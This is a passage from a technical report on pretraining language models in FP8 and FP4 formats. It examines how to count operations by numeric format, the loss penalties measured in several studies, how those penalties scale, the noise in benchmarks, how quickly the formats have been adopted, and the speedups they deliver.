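Equal counting doesn't require a breakdown by format, but the other two counting rules do. An analyst can work one out from a model's architecture by listing every matrix multiplication, calculating its FLOP per token and adding up the totals for each format. For a linear layer, the cost per token is

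2 × inputs × outputs for each of the three multiplications.

Attention also multiplies activations by one another, without weights. In a standard Transformer, two such products in the forward pass compare each token with earlier ones and combine the results. Each takes 2 × (number of heads × head size) × (average number of tokens compared) operations, and the backward pass takes twice as many as the forward pass. NVIDIA's recipe leaves these products in BF16 or FP32. Ding and colleagues went further than most and moved some of them to NVFP4, but kept three of the seven products in BF16 because rounding them caused much larger errors.

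NVIDIA's 1.2-billion-parameter model makes a convenient example because it is an ordinary Transformer with published dimensions. Each block has a width of 2,048, a feed-forward width of 6,144, 16 query heads and 8 key and value heads of size 128. The number of weights is:

- query and output projections: 2 × 2,048 × 2,048 = 8.4 million
- key and value projections: 2 × 2,048 × 1,024 = 4.2 million
- feed-forward layers: 2 × 2,048 × 6,144 = 25.2 million

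The total is 37.7 million weights, which take 6 × 37.7 million = 226 million FLOP per token. With sequences of 8,192 tokens, each token is compared with about 4,096 others on average. The attention products therefore take 3 × 2 × 2 × 2,048 × 4,096 = 101 million FLOP per token. In a block whose linear layers are all in NVFP4, the 4-bit share is

226 ÷ (226 + 101) = 69%.

For the whole model, the output layer also counts. It turns the final activations into a score for each of 131,072 possible tokens. The breakdown when NVIDIA kept the last four of the 20 blocks in BF16 is:

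| Part of the model | Format | Million FLOP per token | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layers, first 16 blocks | NVFP4 | 3,624 | 44% |
| Linear layers, last 4 blocks | BF16 | 906 | 11% |
| Attention products | BF16 or FP32 | 2,013 | 25% |
| Output layer | BF16 or FP32 | 1,611 | 20% |

Although 80% of the blocks are "in NVFP4", less than half of the operations are. If everything else is in BF16, weighting by bit width gives

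0.44 × 0.25 + 0.56 × 1 = 0.67

of the unweighted count, rather than the 0.25 that an analyst would get by treating the whole run as 4-bit. If the output layer is in FP32, it counts double and the result is 0.86.

Larger models spend a smaller share of their compute on attention products and the output layer. The same calculation for NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model gives a 4-bit share of about 76%, assuming the same vocabulary and an even mix of layer types among the exempt blocks. That model mostly uses Mamba-2 layers instead of attention, and the estimate leaves out the small amount of arithmetic in their recurrent step.

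The share of operations in FP4 also affects weights based on loss, because a loss gap reflects the whole run, including the operations that stayed in higher precision. If a run with 44% of its operations in FP4 is worth 80% of its count, the FP4 operations have an average weight of 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.44 = 0.55. Applying 0.80 to each FP4 operation in a run with a larger 4-bit share would overstate their weight.

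Formats can also change during a run. Fishman and colleagues used NVFP4 for 72% of their model's pretraining tokens and BF16 for the rest. In the BF16 stages, they passed each token through some of the layers up to four times, which raised the compute per token by about a quarter. The NVFP4 stage therefore accounts for at most about two-thirds of the operations.

To let outsiders calculate the shares, a developer would need to publish:

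- the dimensions of each type of layer, the vocabulary size and the sequence length
- the format of each of the three multiplications, for each type of layer
- the layers exempted from the low-precision format, and the format they used instead
- the formats of the attention products and the output layer
- the number of tokens trained in each format, if it changed
- whether the chips did the low-precision arithmetic or only simulated it

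Many research runs only simulate FP4. Ding and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter model on A800 chips, which have no FP4 mode. They rounded numbers to 4-bit values but multiplied them in a higher-precision format. The run is good evidence about FP4's effect on loss, but an analyst counting the operations performed should record none as FP4.

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super report comes close to this standard, with a table of formats by layer type. In a typical mixture-of-experts layer of that model, about 95% of linear-layer operations are in NVFP4. In a Mamba-2 layer, about 69% are in NVFP4 and the other 31% are in MXFP8, because NVIDIA found that too many values in the output projection became zero in NVFP4. These figures don't apply to the last 15% of the network, which is in BF16. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which covers a larger model in the same family, lists nearly the same exceptions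 but describes them only as "higher precision", so an analyst has to guess from the earlier report which were 8-bit and which were 16-bit.

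## What FP8 and FP4 pretraining costs in model quality

If we count every operation equally, we assume that an FP8 or FP4 operation contributes about as much to a model as a BF16 one. Researchers test this by training the same model twice on the same data, once in FP8 or FP4 and once in a longer format, and comparing the losses. Well-designed FP8 runs end with almost the same loss as BF16 runs. FP4 runs mostly end with a loss about 0.6% to 2% higher than the longer-format run, and the evidence conflicts on whether this gap shrinks in larger runs.

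Some papers report perplexity instead of loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so at a loss of 2, a 1% gap in loss is a 2% gap in perplexity. All the gaps below are in loss.

### FP8 against BF16

The main problem with FP8 training is instability in long runs, which early experiments were too short to reveal. *Scaling FP8 Training to Trillion-Token LLMs* (Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues, 2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 2 trillion tokens, about 20 times as many as earlier FP8 tests. Ordinary FP8 training became unstable partway through. The paper traces the instability to SwiGLU, a common component that multiplies two projections of the same input. Over a long run, the weights behind the two projections can become aligned, and multiplying the projections then produces outliers too large for FP8. Rescaling the affected values before rounding fixed the problem,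 and the FP8 model performed about as well as the BF16 one.

In *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8*, Mishra and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens in MXFP8 and matched the quality of BF16 training. They had to round the block scales up, because the rounding method in the published standard could push the largest values out of range and make training diverge.

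In both studies, the danger was that the run would fail, and once the team fixed the cause, little or no lasting loss of quality remained. In small experiments, Kim and colleagues likewise fitted a persistent error for MXFP8 of less than 0.1% of their 430-million-parameter model's loss. For most trend lines, an FP8 operation can therefore count as a BF16 operation. Short FP4 tests are a weak guide to long runs, because the FP8 instability appeared only after far more tokens than most FP4 experiments use.

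### NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* describes the longest FP4 run that has a complete higher-precision run for comparison. NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and repeated the run in FP8 on the same tokens. The FP8 run kept three blocks in BF16, compared with ten in the NVFP4 run.

NVIDIA held the learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) constant for the first 8 trillion tokens, and the loss gap between the FP4 and FP8 models stayed below 1%. NVIDIA then lowered the learning rate a hundredfold over the last 2 trillion tokens, a standard final stage called decay or annealing. Loss falls quickly in this stage, but it fell more for the FP8 model, and the gap widened to slightly above 1.5%.

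The two models' benchmark scores hardly differed on average. NVIDIA evaluated both in BF16, so the differences come from training and not from the format used to run the finished models.

| Benchmarks | FP8 | NVFP4 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic and professional knowledge) | 62.62 | 62.58 | −0.04 |
| General, average of 3 including MMLU-Pro | 68.99 | 69.82 | +0.83 |
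| Mathematics, average of 2 | 86.20 | 86.88 | +0.68 |
| Multilingual, average of 2 | 77.93 | 80.24 | +2.31 |
| Code, average of 2 | 59.52 | 56.67 | −2.85 |
| Common sense, average of 5 | 77.29 | 76.75 | −0.54 |

The often-quoted MMLU-Pro result is one of the closest matches among the 14 tests. The differences range from −3.2 to +3.7 points and average almost zero. NVIDIA suspects that the lower coding scores are partly noise, since one of the two coding scores fell sharply at the last checkpoint.

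NVIDIA also tried switching the NVFP4 run to BF16 at 8.2 trillion tokens, shortly after the learning rate began to decay, and the final loss matched the FP8 run's. Switching only the forward pass reduced the gap from 1.5% to 0.5%, although this put just 6% of the run's computation into BF16 (a third of the computation in the last 18% of the run). Switching only the backward pass didn't help. Switching for less than the last 1% of tokens closed only part of the gap, presumably because the learning rate was by then too low for the weights to adjust.

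So most of the damage from NVFP4 is reversible. A run that spends 82% of its tokens in NVFP4 and finishes in BF16 can match the final loss of an FP8 run, in which case a loss-based weight should be about the same for its NVFP4 operations as for FP8 ones. Fishman and colleagues did something similar with Dory1.0-4B, switching to BF16 shortly after they began to lower the learning rate at 4.5 trillion tokens. They published no comparable run trained entirely in BF16, so the quality gap can't be measured from theirs.

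Researchers disagree somewhat about why the gap widens late in training. Ding and colleagues cite the explanation in *FP4 All the Way* (Chmiel and colleagues, 2025) that gradients get weaker as training proceeds, while the rounding noise in them stays about the same. Once the size of the gradient falls below √3 times the standard deviation of the noise, further training in FP4 becomes less effective. If so, switching the backward pass to higher precision should restore progress, and Chmiel and colleagues reported that it did. But NVIDIA found that nearly all the recovery in its own models came from switching the forward pass.

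In a second NVIDIA experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens ended with a loss about 1.5% above the BF16 baseline in NVFP4 and about 2.5% above it in MXFP4. NVIDIA then trained MXFP4 versions for longer, and MXFP4 needed 1.36 trillion tokens to reach the loss that NVFP4 reached with 1 trillion. At this model size, closing a gap of about one percentage point between the two formats took 36% more training, which is a rare direct measurement of a loss gap in terms of compute.

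### Nemotron 3 Ultra

The largest public test of 4-bit training is Nemotron 3 Ultra, which NVIDIA released in June 2026. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion active per token. NVIDIA trained it on 20 trillion tokens with the NVFP4 recipe. Its training compute was 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule, about nine times that of the 12-billion-parameter run.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* compares NVFP4 with BF16 without a second full training run in BF16, which would have at least doubled the cost. NVIDIA copied the model at three points in the NVFP4 run, switched each copy entirely to BF16 and trained it for another 74 billion tokens. It then compared each copy's loss with that of the NVFP4 run over the same tokens.

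| Branch from | Gap over the first 5 billion tokens | Gap over the last 5 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion tokens | 0.27% | 0.33% |
| 10 trillion tokens | 0.28% | 0.34% |
| 16 trillion tokens | 0.25% | 0.03% |

The gaps average below 0.4%, far less than in the 12-billion-parameter run. But a branch is only a proxy for a full BF16 run, because it starts from weights already trained on trillions of tokens in NVFP4. Switching to BF16 stops further NVFP4 rounding errors but doesn't undo the effects of earlier ones. A branch of 74 billion tokens is 0.37% of the whole run. To recover fully, the 12-billion-parameter model had 24 times as many BF16 tokens and a falling learning rate. The first two gaps also grew from the start of the branch to the end. The gap to a model trained in BF16 from the beginning could therefore be well above 0.34%.

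The three branches also don't cover the last 5 trillion tokens of training, when NVIDIA lowered Ultra's learning rate. In the 12-billion-parameter run, the gap grew by more than half as the learning rate fell. Agrusa and colleagues also saw it grow during decay in both of their models, with the old recipe and the improved one. The measured gap of about 0.3% therefore applies to Ultra in mid-training, not to the finished model.

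The gap in the last row is only 0.03% because both models were getting worse, not because NVFP4 had improved. Around 16 trillion tokens the training loss began to rise, and the BF16 branch diverged in the same way as the NVFP4 run. NVIDIA discarded this stretch of training, including the branch at 16 trillion, and went back to the checkpoint at 15 trillion tokens. It avoided the divergence by immediately starting to lower the learning rate, and it cut the planned length of the run to 20 trillion tokens.

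NVIDIA didn't find the cause. The BF16 branch also diverged, so 4-bit rounding wasn't necessary for the divergence to continue, but it could still have helped start it. Activations in the early layers had begun to grow unusually at about 7.5 trillion tokens and spiked drastically at about 11 trillion, so the branch started from a model that already had problems. A BF16 branch from the 5-trillion-token checkpoint, continued past 16 trillion, would have been a much better test, but it would have taken more than half as much compute as the original run.

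A change outside the 4-bit arithmetic caused an earlier divergence, at about 8 trillion tokens. NVIDIA had started adding up the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of FP32 to speed up communication between chips. Ultra has two extra modules that predict tokens further ahead, and their contributions to those gradients were so small that BF16 rounded them away. Going back to FP32 made training stable again.

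### Tests of other formats and by other groups

NVIDIA designed NVFP4, sells the chips that run it and produced the largest comparisons. Results from other organisations are therefore valuable, although several of those organisations promote their own formats.

Zhao and colleagues, at the Chinese company Ant Group, proposed UFP4, a training recipe with evenly spaced 4-bit values. They compared it with BF16 and with a recipe based on the usual E2M1 values:

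| Model | Loss gap with UFP4 | Loss gap with E2M1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, dense | 0.97% | 1.26% |
| 7.9 billion, mixture of experts | 1.85% | 2.36% |
| 124 billion, mixture of experts | 1.39% | 1.73% |

UFP4 reduced the gap by about a fifth on every model. Its gap on the 124-billion-parameter model is still four times the one NVIDIA measured in Ultra's branches. Zhao and colleagues compared against complete BF16 runs, which may account for part of the difference.

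Huawei tested its own format, HiFloat4, on its Ascend chips, simulating it in BF16 because no Ascend chip yet has circuits for it. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* compares HiFloat4 with NVFP4 and MXFP4 on three models, each trained on 50 billion tokens with every linear layer except the output layer in 4 bits. The cells give the loss gap to BF16 and, in brackets, the percentage-point change in average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

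| Model | MXFP4 | NVFP4 | HiFloat4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPangu-1B | 1.75% (−1.59) | 1.26% (−1.41) | 1.25% (−0.71) |
| Llama3-8B | 1.44% (−0.71) | 0.99% (−1.29) | 0.85% (−0.24) |
| Qwen3-MoE-30B | 1.55% (−1.21) | 0.99% (−0.91) | 0.88% (−1.18) |

The Huawei team accepts that HiFloat4's lead over NVFP4 is too small to separate from random variation between runs, and argues for HiFloat4 on the grounds that it needs fewer corrective techniques. The NVFP4 result is more useful for counting operations. Huawei, a competitor using different chips and software and no exempt layers, measured a gap of about 1% for NVIDIA's format, in line with NVIDIA's own mid-sized experiments.

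Ding and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, used their Full-Stack FP4 method to train a 3-billion-parameter model in NVFP4 on 64 billion tokens. The final loss was 2.286, compared with 2.267 in BF16, a gap of 0.838%. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 49.76%, compared with 49.86% in BF16. The team interpolated between points on the loss curves to estimate that the FP4 model would need 7.8% more tokens to match the BF16 model's loss.

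That comparison slightly favours FP4, because the FP4 model had about 3% more parameters than the BF16 one. The extra parameters come from a small high-precision branch that the method adds to each linear layer. In a test on a 1-billion-parameter model, adding a plain version of such a branch to BF16 training lowered the loss by 0.24%. The 7.8% may also be too low, because if the learning rate was falling at the time, the loss was dropping faster per token than it would between separate runs of different lengths.

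*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports one of the smallest gaps from a complete pair of runs. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 60 billion tokens ended 0.588% above BF16, down from 0.939% before the researchers added a correction for outliers. The gap was larger with the MXFP4 method that Hu ran on real FP4 circuits, which left an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model 2.11% above BF16 after 160 billion tokens. Format and method together can change the penalty by a factor of three or more, so a single figure for "FP4" would be misleading.

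### Does the penalty grow or shrink with scale?

A frontier run uses far more compute than any of these experiments, so how the quality gap changes with compute matters more than its size in any one experiment. The gap should shrink as runs grow if FP4 acts like a fixed loss of parameters or data, but it should level off if Kim and colleagues are right about persistent errors. The runs below all used NVFP4, and their operation counts come from the 6ND rule.

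| Run | Tokens | Operations (FLOP) | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, 1.3B | 60 billion | 4.7 × 10²⁰ | 0.59% |
| Ding and colleagues, 3B | 64 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 0.84% |
| *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs*, 8B | 50 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 0.99% |
| Hu, 8B, last four blocks in BF16 | 160 billion | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 0.87% |
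| Agrusa and colleagues, 30B (3B active) | 1 trillion | 1.9 × 10²² | just under 0.81% |
| Agrusa and colleagues, 8B | 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²² | just under 1.2% |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, 8B | 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²² | about 1.5% |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, 12B, against FP8 | 10 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | just over 1.5% |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 550B (55B active), branch at 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.34% |

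These rows don't reliably show how the gap changes with compute, because the methods differ from row to row and the last row is the only one without a complete matching run in higher precision. The gap appears to grow with compute across the other rows, but the last row is the largest run and has the smallest gap.

Comparisons within a single study are more informative. Zhao and colleagues trained a series of models from 10 million to 324 million parameters, and the fitted gap between FP4 and BF16 fell as compute rose. Across their three large models, the gap nearly doubled from the smallest to the middle one and then fell, but the first change is harder to interpret because it also involves a switch from a dense model to a mixture of experts. In Huawei's experiments, the NVFP4 gap fell from 1.26% for the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.99% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Ding and colleagues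 instead found that the gap for their full method rose with model size, from 0.62% for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens to 0.84% for a 3-billion-parameter model.

Treating model size and training length separately resolves part of the conflict. Huawei trained larger models on the same number of tokens, and the gap shrank. NVIDIA went from 8 to 12 billion parameters but from 1 to 10 trillion tokens, and the gap stayed at about 1.5%. Forward rounding causes most of the loss in quality and behaves much like a loss of parameters, which extra data can't repair. If NVFP4 removed a constant share of the parameters, the 2022 Chinchilla formula would predict a fall from 1.5% to only about 1.4% between NVIDIA's two runs. The flat result is therefore compatible with both a constant proportional loss of parameters and a persistent error. Huawei also warns that its 50-billion-token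 runs probably understate the gap in a long run.

Ultra is the best test of the two predictions because it is the only run with many more active parameters. Given the 1% gap on the 12-billion-parameter model before decay, the same formula with a constant penalty predicts a gap of about 0.6% at 55 billion parameters and 0.3% at 550 billion. Ultra is a mixture of experts, so it should fall between the two. The gap in the branches was 0.25% to 0.34%, at or just below the bottom of that range.

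Kim and colleagues' constants predict a much larger gap. Their persistent errors for NVFP4 add up to 0.023, or 2% of Ultra's mid-run training loss of about 1.13. That is six times the largest gap that NVIDIA measured. Some of the discrepancy can be explained without either result being wrong. NVIDIA kept the last 15% of Ultra's layers in higher precision, whereas Kim and colleagues rounded every block. Ultra's much lower loss suggests that its text was more predictable, and rounding errors may do less harm on such text. A short branch may also not have recovered all the quality lost to NVFP4. But in Kim and colleagues' law, the forward error comes from rounding the weights in the forward pass, which a branch stops doing at its first step, so most of the error should disappear fairly soon.

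On balance, the evidence suggests that the penalty shrinks as models get larger, but not as training gets longer. A small persistent error remains possible. Ultra's gap was the same at 10 trillion tokens as at 5 trillion, as both laws predict when model size doesn't change. Kim and colleagues' largest run used only about 1/40,000 of Ultra's compute, so their form of law could plausibly still hold with a much smaller constant.

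The remaining uncertainty affects the count because, at Ultra's size, the conversions based on the Chinchilla law turn a gap of 0.3% into a weight of roughly 0.7 to 0.8, and a gap of 1% into a weight of roughly 0.4 to 0.5. If the decay stage widened Ultra's gap by the same proportion as the 12-billion-parameter model's, the finished model's gap would be about 0.5%.

### Do small loss gaps show up in benchmarks?

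Benchmark scores are too noisy to show on their own that a loss gap of 1% is harmless, though developers often argue that it is because the scores barely change. Agrusa and colleagues trained each of their two models three times with NVIDIA's original recipe. On the 30-billion-parameter model, MMLU-Pro scores varied by 6.3% of the highest score, and average coding scores by 6.8%. With that much variation, detecting a true difference of 1% on MMLU-Pro would take about a hundred runs in each format. NVIDIA's nearly equal scores of 62.58 and 62.62 come from one run in each format.

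The same noise could also explain the bad results. The 12-billion-parameter model's coding average was 4.8% lower in NVFP4 than in FP8, but Agrusa and colleagues saw differences that large between identical runs of their own models. Their improved recipe had smaller loss gaps than NVIDIA's original one, but only two of 12 benchmark results changed by more than the noise, both for the better. Hu likewise found that FP4 methods ranked differently by benchmark score than by training loss.

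Full-Stack FP4 reports five accuracy scores, each between 0.03 and 0.16 points lower than in BF16. Repeated runs in a single format typically differ by more than that, so the close match is partly luck.

Pooling results gives a clearer answer. In Huawei's experiments, all nine averages were lower than BF16's, by 0.2 to 1.6 points. The nine comparisons aren't independent, because all three formats are compared with the same BF16 run for each model. The averages also depend heavily on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which scores changed by −7.2 to +5.0 points. Without BoolQ, HiFloat4's apparent advantage on Llama3-8B nearly vanishes, with its average 1.1 points below BF16's and NVFP4's 1.2 points below.

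HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a short text, gives much steadier scores because it has about 10,000 questions. Scores fell by 0.1 to 2 points in all nine of Huawei's comparisons, in NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter run and in Full-Stack FP4. These drops are small but too consistent to be noise. On each of Huawei's three models, the drop was largest for MXFP4, the format with the largest loss gap. HellaSwag is close to plain text prediction, so a loss gap should appear there first. It is still unclear whether the same gap affects mathematics or programming.

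There is no such comparison for Ultra. Its report gives scores for a "BF16" and an "NVFP4" version, such as 71.9 and 69.7 on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but both versions come from the same NVFP4 pretraining run. The NVFP4 version is the finished model compressed to 4 bits to make it cheaper to run, so the difference in scores measures the quality lost from running the model in FP4, not from pretraining in it. Ultra's base model beats several other open base models on MMLU-Pro by about 10 points or more, but its data and design also differ from theirs.

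### Comparisons nobody has published

Among these, the longest FP4 run with a complete matching BF16 run covers 1 trillion tokens, and the longest with a matching FP8 run covers 10 trillion. No published FP4 comparison reaches the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the only one above 10²⁴ FLOP relies on short branches.

A BF16 branch that runs from the start of the learning rate decay to the end of training would fill the largest gap in the evidence with the least compute. For Ultra, that would have been the last 5 trillion tokens, or a quarter of the training. Comparing the finished model with the branch would have measured the differences in loss and benchmark scores, although not relative to a model trained in BF16 throughout.

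Repeated BF16 runs are missing at every large model size. Agrusa and colleagues repeated only their NVFP4 runs, and Huawei used several random seeds only for its 1-billion-parameter model. Without repeated BF16 runs, nobody can tell whether a gap of 0.3% is larger than the usual difference between two BF16 models of the same design.

It is also unknown whether a pretraining gap persists after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers now put base models through long stages of both and judge the results on multi-step tasks such as operating software. The benchmark comparisons between FP4 and higher-precision pretraining described here used base models and mostly short questions. Later training might erase a gap of 1%, or many small errors might add up over a task with hundreds of steps. To find out, a developer would have to give the same post-training to two models that differ only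 in pretraining precision.

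## Which formats disclosed training runs used and how much speed they gained

The quality penalty affects a compute trend only if developers train in the new formats and use the added speed to do more operations. Developers have disclosed large runs in FP8 since late 2024 and in 4-bit formats since 2026. In published comparisons, switching to a lower-precision format made training 1.08 to 1.73 times as fast, although the chip's peak throughput was two to four times as high in that format.

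### How quickly new formats spread

Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) covers 837 notable models released between 2008 and 2025 and identifies the training format of 272 of them, about a third, from technical reports and published code. FP16 and BF16 each reached half of new models in about their third year and became the default within five years. If FP8 followed the same pattern, it could be standard by around 2028, and 4-bit training might come after it. Epoch AI found very similar trends in a larger dataset, with 570 models whose format it identified.

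These are the main large runs whose developers have described a low-precision format. The first two models came shortly before the study, which Epoch AI published in May 2025, and the other two came after it:

| Model | Announced | Low-precision formats in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | FP8 in the linear layers |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025 | FP8, layers not specified |
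| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | NVFP4 in most linear layers |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 2026 | NVFP4 in the experts' forward pass, MXFP8 in the backward pass |

*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report on NVIDIA's training software, adds MiniMax-M2 and Ant Group's Ling-2.0 to the list of large FP8 runs. FP8 has spread beyond its first users, as Epoch AI expected. But 4-bit training began before FP8 became standard, and some runs now use both formats.

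A list of announcements can't show what share of models use a format, because developers are more likely to advertise a new format than to mention BF16. The March 2026 Megatron Core report still calls BF16 "standard practice". The projection for 2028 therefore remains plausible but unconfirmed.

Mixed-precision runs also make adoption harder to define. Epoch AI gives each model one label and labels these runs by their shorter format, on the grounds that it handles most of the computation. That rule would mislabel Inkling 2 Small as a 4-bit model. The run used NVFP4 only in the forward pass of the expert layers, and the forward pass accounts for only a third of the operations in the linear layers, so well under a third of the run was in 4 bits.

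### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Behemoth

DeepSeek-V3's training is the best-documented large FP8 run. The model is a mixture-of-experts with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), no developer had trained a large open model in FP8 before.

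The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using FP8 inputs for all three multiplications in the linear layers. DeepSeek kept the attention products, the output layer, normalisation and the routing of tokens to experts in BF16 or FP32. It compared FP8 with BF16 training only on two earlier models, with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, each trained on about a trillion tokens. The FP8 loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss, which DeepSeek considers no larger than the random variation between runs. Other well-designed FP8 runs had similarly small gaps.

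The H800's Tensor Cores add up FP8 products with only about 14 bits of precision. In DeepSeek's test with sums of 4,096 products, this caused errors of up to nearly 2%. DeepSeek therefore wrote software that moves the partial sums to the chip's general-purpose circuits after every 128 products and adds them there in FP32. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argues that the need for such custom software confirms that earlier FP8 methods weren't economically viable. This reading is reasonable, and it implies that much of the FP8 capacity in early H100 clusters was of little use for training large models.

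Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek report a training speed of 385 teraFLOP/s per chip, or 38.9% of the BF16 peak. Their other figures confirm it. The cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day at about 250 billion operations per token:

272.8 × 10⁹ × 250 × 10⁹ ÷ (86,400 seconds × 2,048 chips) ≈ 3.85 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

A second reported speed, 432 teraFLOP/s, includes attention products between each token and the tokens after it. A language model doesn't use those products, and efficient software skips most of them. If one developer reported 432 with them included and another reported 385 without them, the 12% difference would come only from the counting convention.

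Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports a similar speed for Behemoth, a mixture-of-experts model with 288 billion active parameters and nearly 2 trillion in total. Meta trained it in FP8 on 32,000 GPUs at 390 teraFLOP/s each. If Meta used the full Llama 4 data mixture of more than 30 trillion tokens, the 6ND rule gives at least 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would take about 48 days at the reported speed.

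Meta claims that FP8 training didn't sacrifice quality but gives no comparison with BF16. Outsiders can't check the claim because Meta dropped Behemoth before release, reportedly for poor performance, according to *llama 4*, a page of notes on the model family. The poor performance may have had nothing to do with FP8.

Neither company published the speed of the same model in BF16, so these runs don't show how much time FP8 saved. If Meta used H100s, both runs reached about 20% of the FP8 peak, or 39% of the BF16 peak, which is typical for a BF16 run.

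### Inkling 2 Small

Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) presents a mixture-of-experts model with 594 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. The company describes its training as "end-to-end" 4-bit, meaning that it used the same mix of formats from the start of pretraining to the end of reinforcement learning. Only the expert layers' forward pass used NVFP4, and the backward pass used MXFP8.

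Kim and colleagues' scaling law favours the reverse for medium-sized runs, with MXFP8 in the forward pass and NVFP4 in the backward pass. Thinking Machines Lab was more concerned about bias in the gradients, and it also wanted a model that would run in 4 bits. Because the model trains with 4-bit rounding in the forward pass, the company doesn't have to calibrate a compressed version afterwards. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a similar choice for a model with 26.4 billion parameters, which has most of its weights in NVFP4 during both training and use and its last four layers in MXFP8.

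In the company's largest jobs, the Inkling 2 Small recipe was 8% faster than full MXFP8 in pretraining and 20% faster in reinforcement learning. Both gains are far below the threefold difference between the GB300's peak FP4 and FP8 speeds.

Reinforcement learning gained more because the model spends much of that stage generating text, often tens of thousands of tokens per attempt. The chip loads weights from memory for each new token. An NVFP4 weight takes 4.5 bits instead of MXFP8's 8.25, so the chip moves 45% less data for those weights. This speedup depends more on the number of bits per weight than on the chip's peak rate of arithmetic.

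### Amdahl's law

On a GB300, the NVFP4 peak is six times the BF16 peak. No published training run has come close to a sixfold speedup, mainly because the format speeds up only part of the work. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the overall effect:

speedup = 1 ÷ [(1 − f) + f ÷ s].

Here f is the share of the original running time spent on the work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that work becomes.

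Suppose a BF16 run takes 100 hours, of which 50 go to matrix multiplications that can use a shorter format.

- FP8 at twice the speed cuts the 50 hours to 25. The run takes 75 hours and is 1.33 times as fast.
- NVFP4 at four times the speed, as on a B200 or GB200, cuts them to 12.5. The run takes 62.5 hours and is 1.6 times as fast.
- NVFP4 at six times the speed, as on a GB300, cuts them to 8.3. The run takes 58.3 hours and is 1.71 times as fast.

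Even if the multiplications took no time, the other work would still take 50 hours, so the run would only be twice as fast. The GB300's FP4 peak is 50% higher than the GB200's, but that shortens this run by only 7%. A developer who already uses FP8 would also gain less from NVFP4. On a GB200, switching would cut the run from 75 hours to 62.5, a speedup of 1.2.

The example is close to what NVIDIA measured on an 8-billion-parameter model with its Megatron Bridge software. The test used B200s, whose peak speed in NVFP4 is four times that in BF16, compared with six times on the GB300. Speed rose from 1,165 teraFLOP/s in BF16 to 1,540 in MXFP8 and 1,850 in NVFP4, or 1.32 and 1.59 times the BF16 speed. The NVFP4 gain didn't come from faster arithmetic alone, because the shorter numbers also freed enough memory for each chip to process four sequences at a time instead of two.

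In a separate test with its MaxText software, NVIDIA compared NVFP4 with FP8 on two Llama models. It used NVFP4 only in the feed-forward layers and kept the attention layers at higher precision. The Megatron Core report compares MXFP8 with BF16 on DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, another mixture of experts, using 256 GB200s. All the comparisons in this table keep the chip the same:

| Model and chip | Change of format | Ratio of peaks | Measured speedup | Implied f |
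|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, GB200 | BF16 to MXFP8 | 2 | 1.22 | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B, GB200 | BF16 to MXFP8 | 2 | 1.22 | 36% |
| 8B model, B200 | BF16 to MXFP8 | 2 | 1.32 | 49% |
| 8B model, B200 | BF16 to NVFP4 | 4 | 1.59 | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B, GB200 | FP8 to NVFP4 | 2 | 1.35 | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B, GB300 | FP8 to NVFP4 | 3 | 1.31 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, GB200 | FP8 to NVFP4 | 2 | 1.44 | 61% |
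| Llama 3.1 405B, GB300 | FP8 to NVFP4 | 3 | 1.73 | 63% |
| Inkling 2 Small, GB300 | MXFP8 to partial NVFP4 | 3 | 1.08 | 11% |

The last column shows the value of f that would produce the measured speedup if the affected multiplications sped up by the full ratio of the peak throughputs. If they sped up by less, their true share of the time was larger than the value shown.

Inkling's 8% speedup is about what its recipe should give, so it doesn't mean that NVFP4 arithmetic itself was slow. If matrix multiplications took half the time of the MXFP8 run, the forward pass would account for a third of that, or 17% of the total. If the expert layers did two-thirds of the forward work, they would take 11% of the total. The half and the two-thirds are illustrative, and part of the 8% may come from compressed communication between chips, which the recipe also includes.

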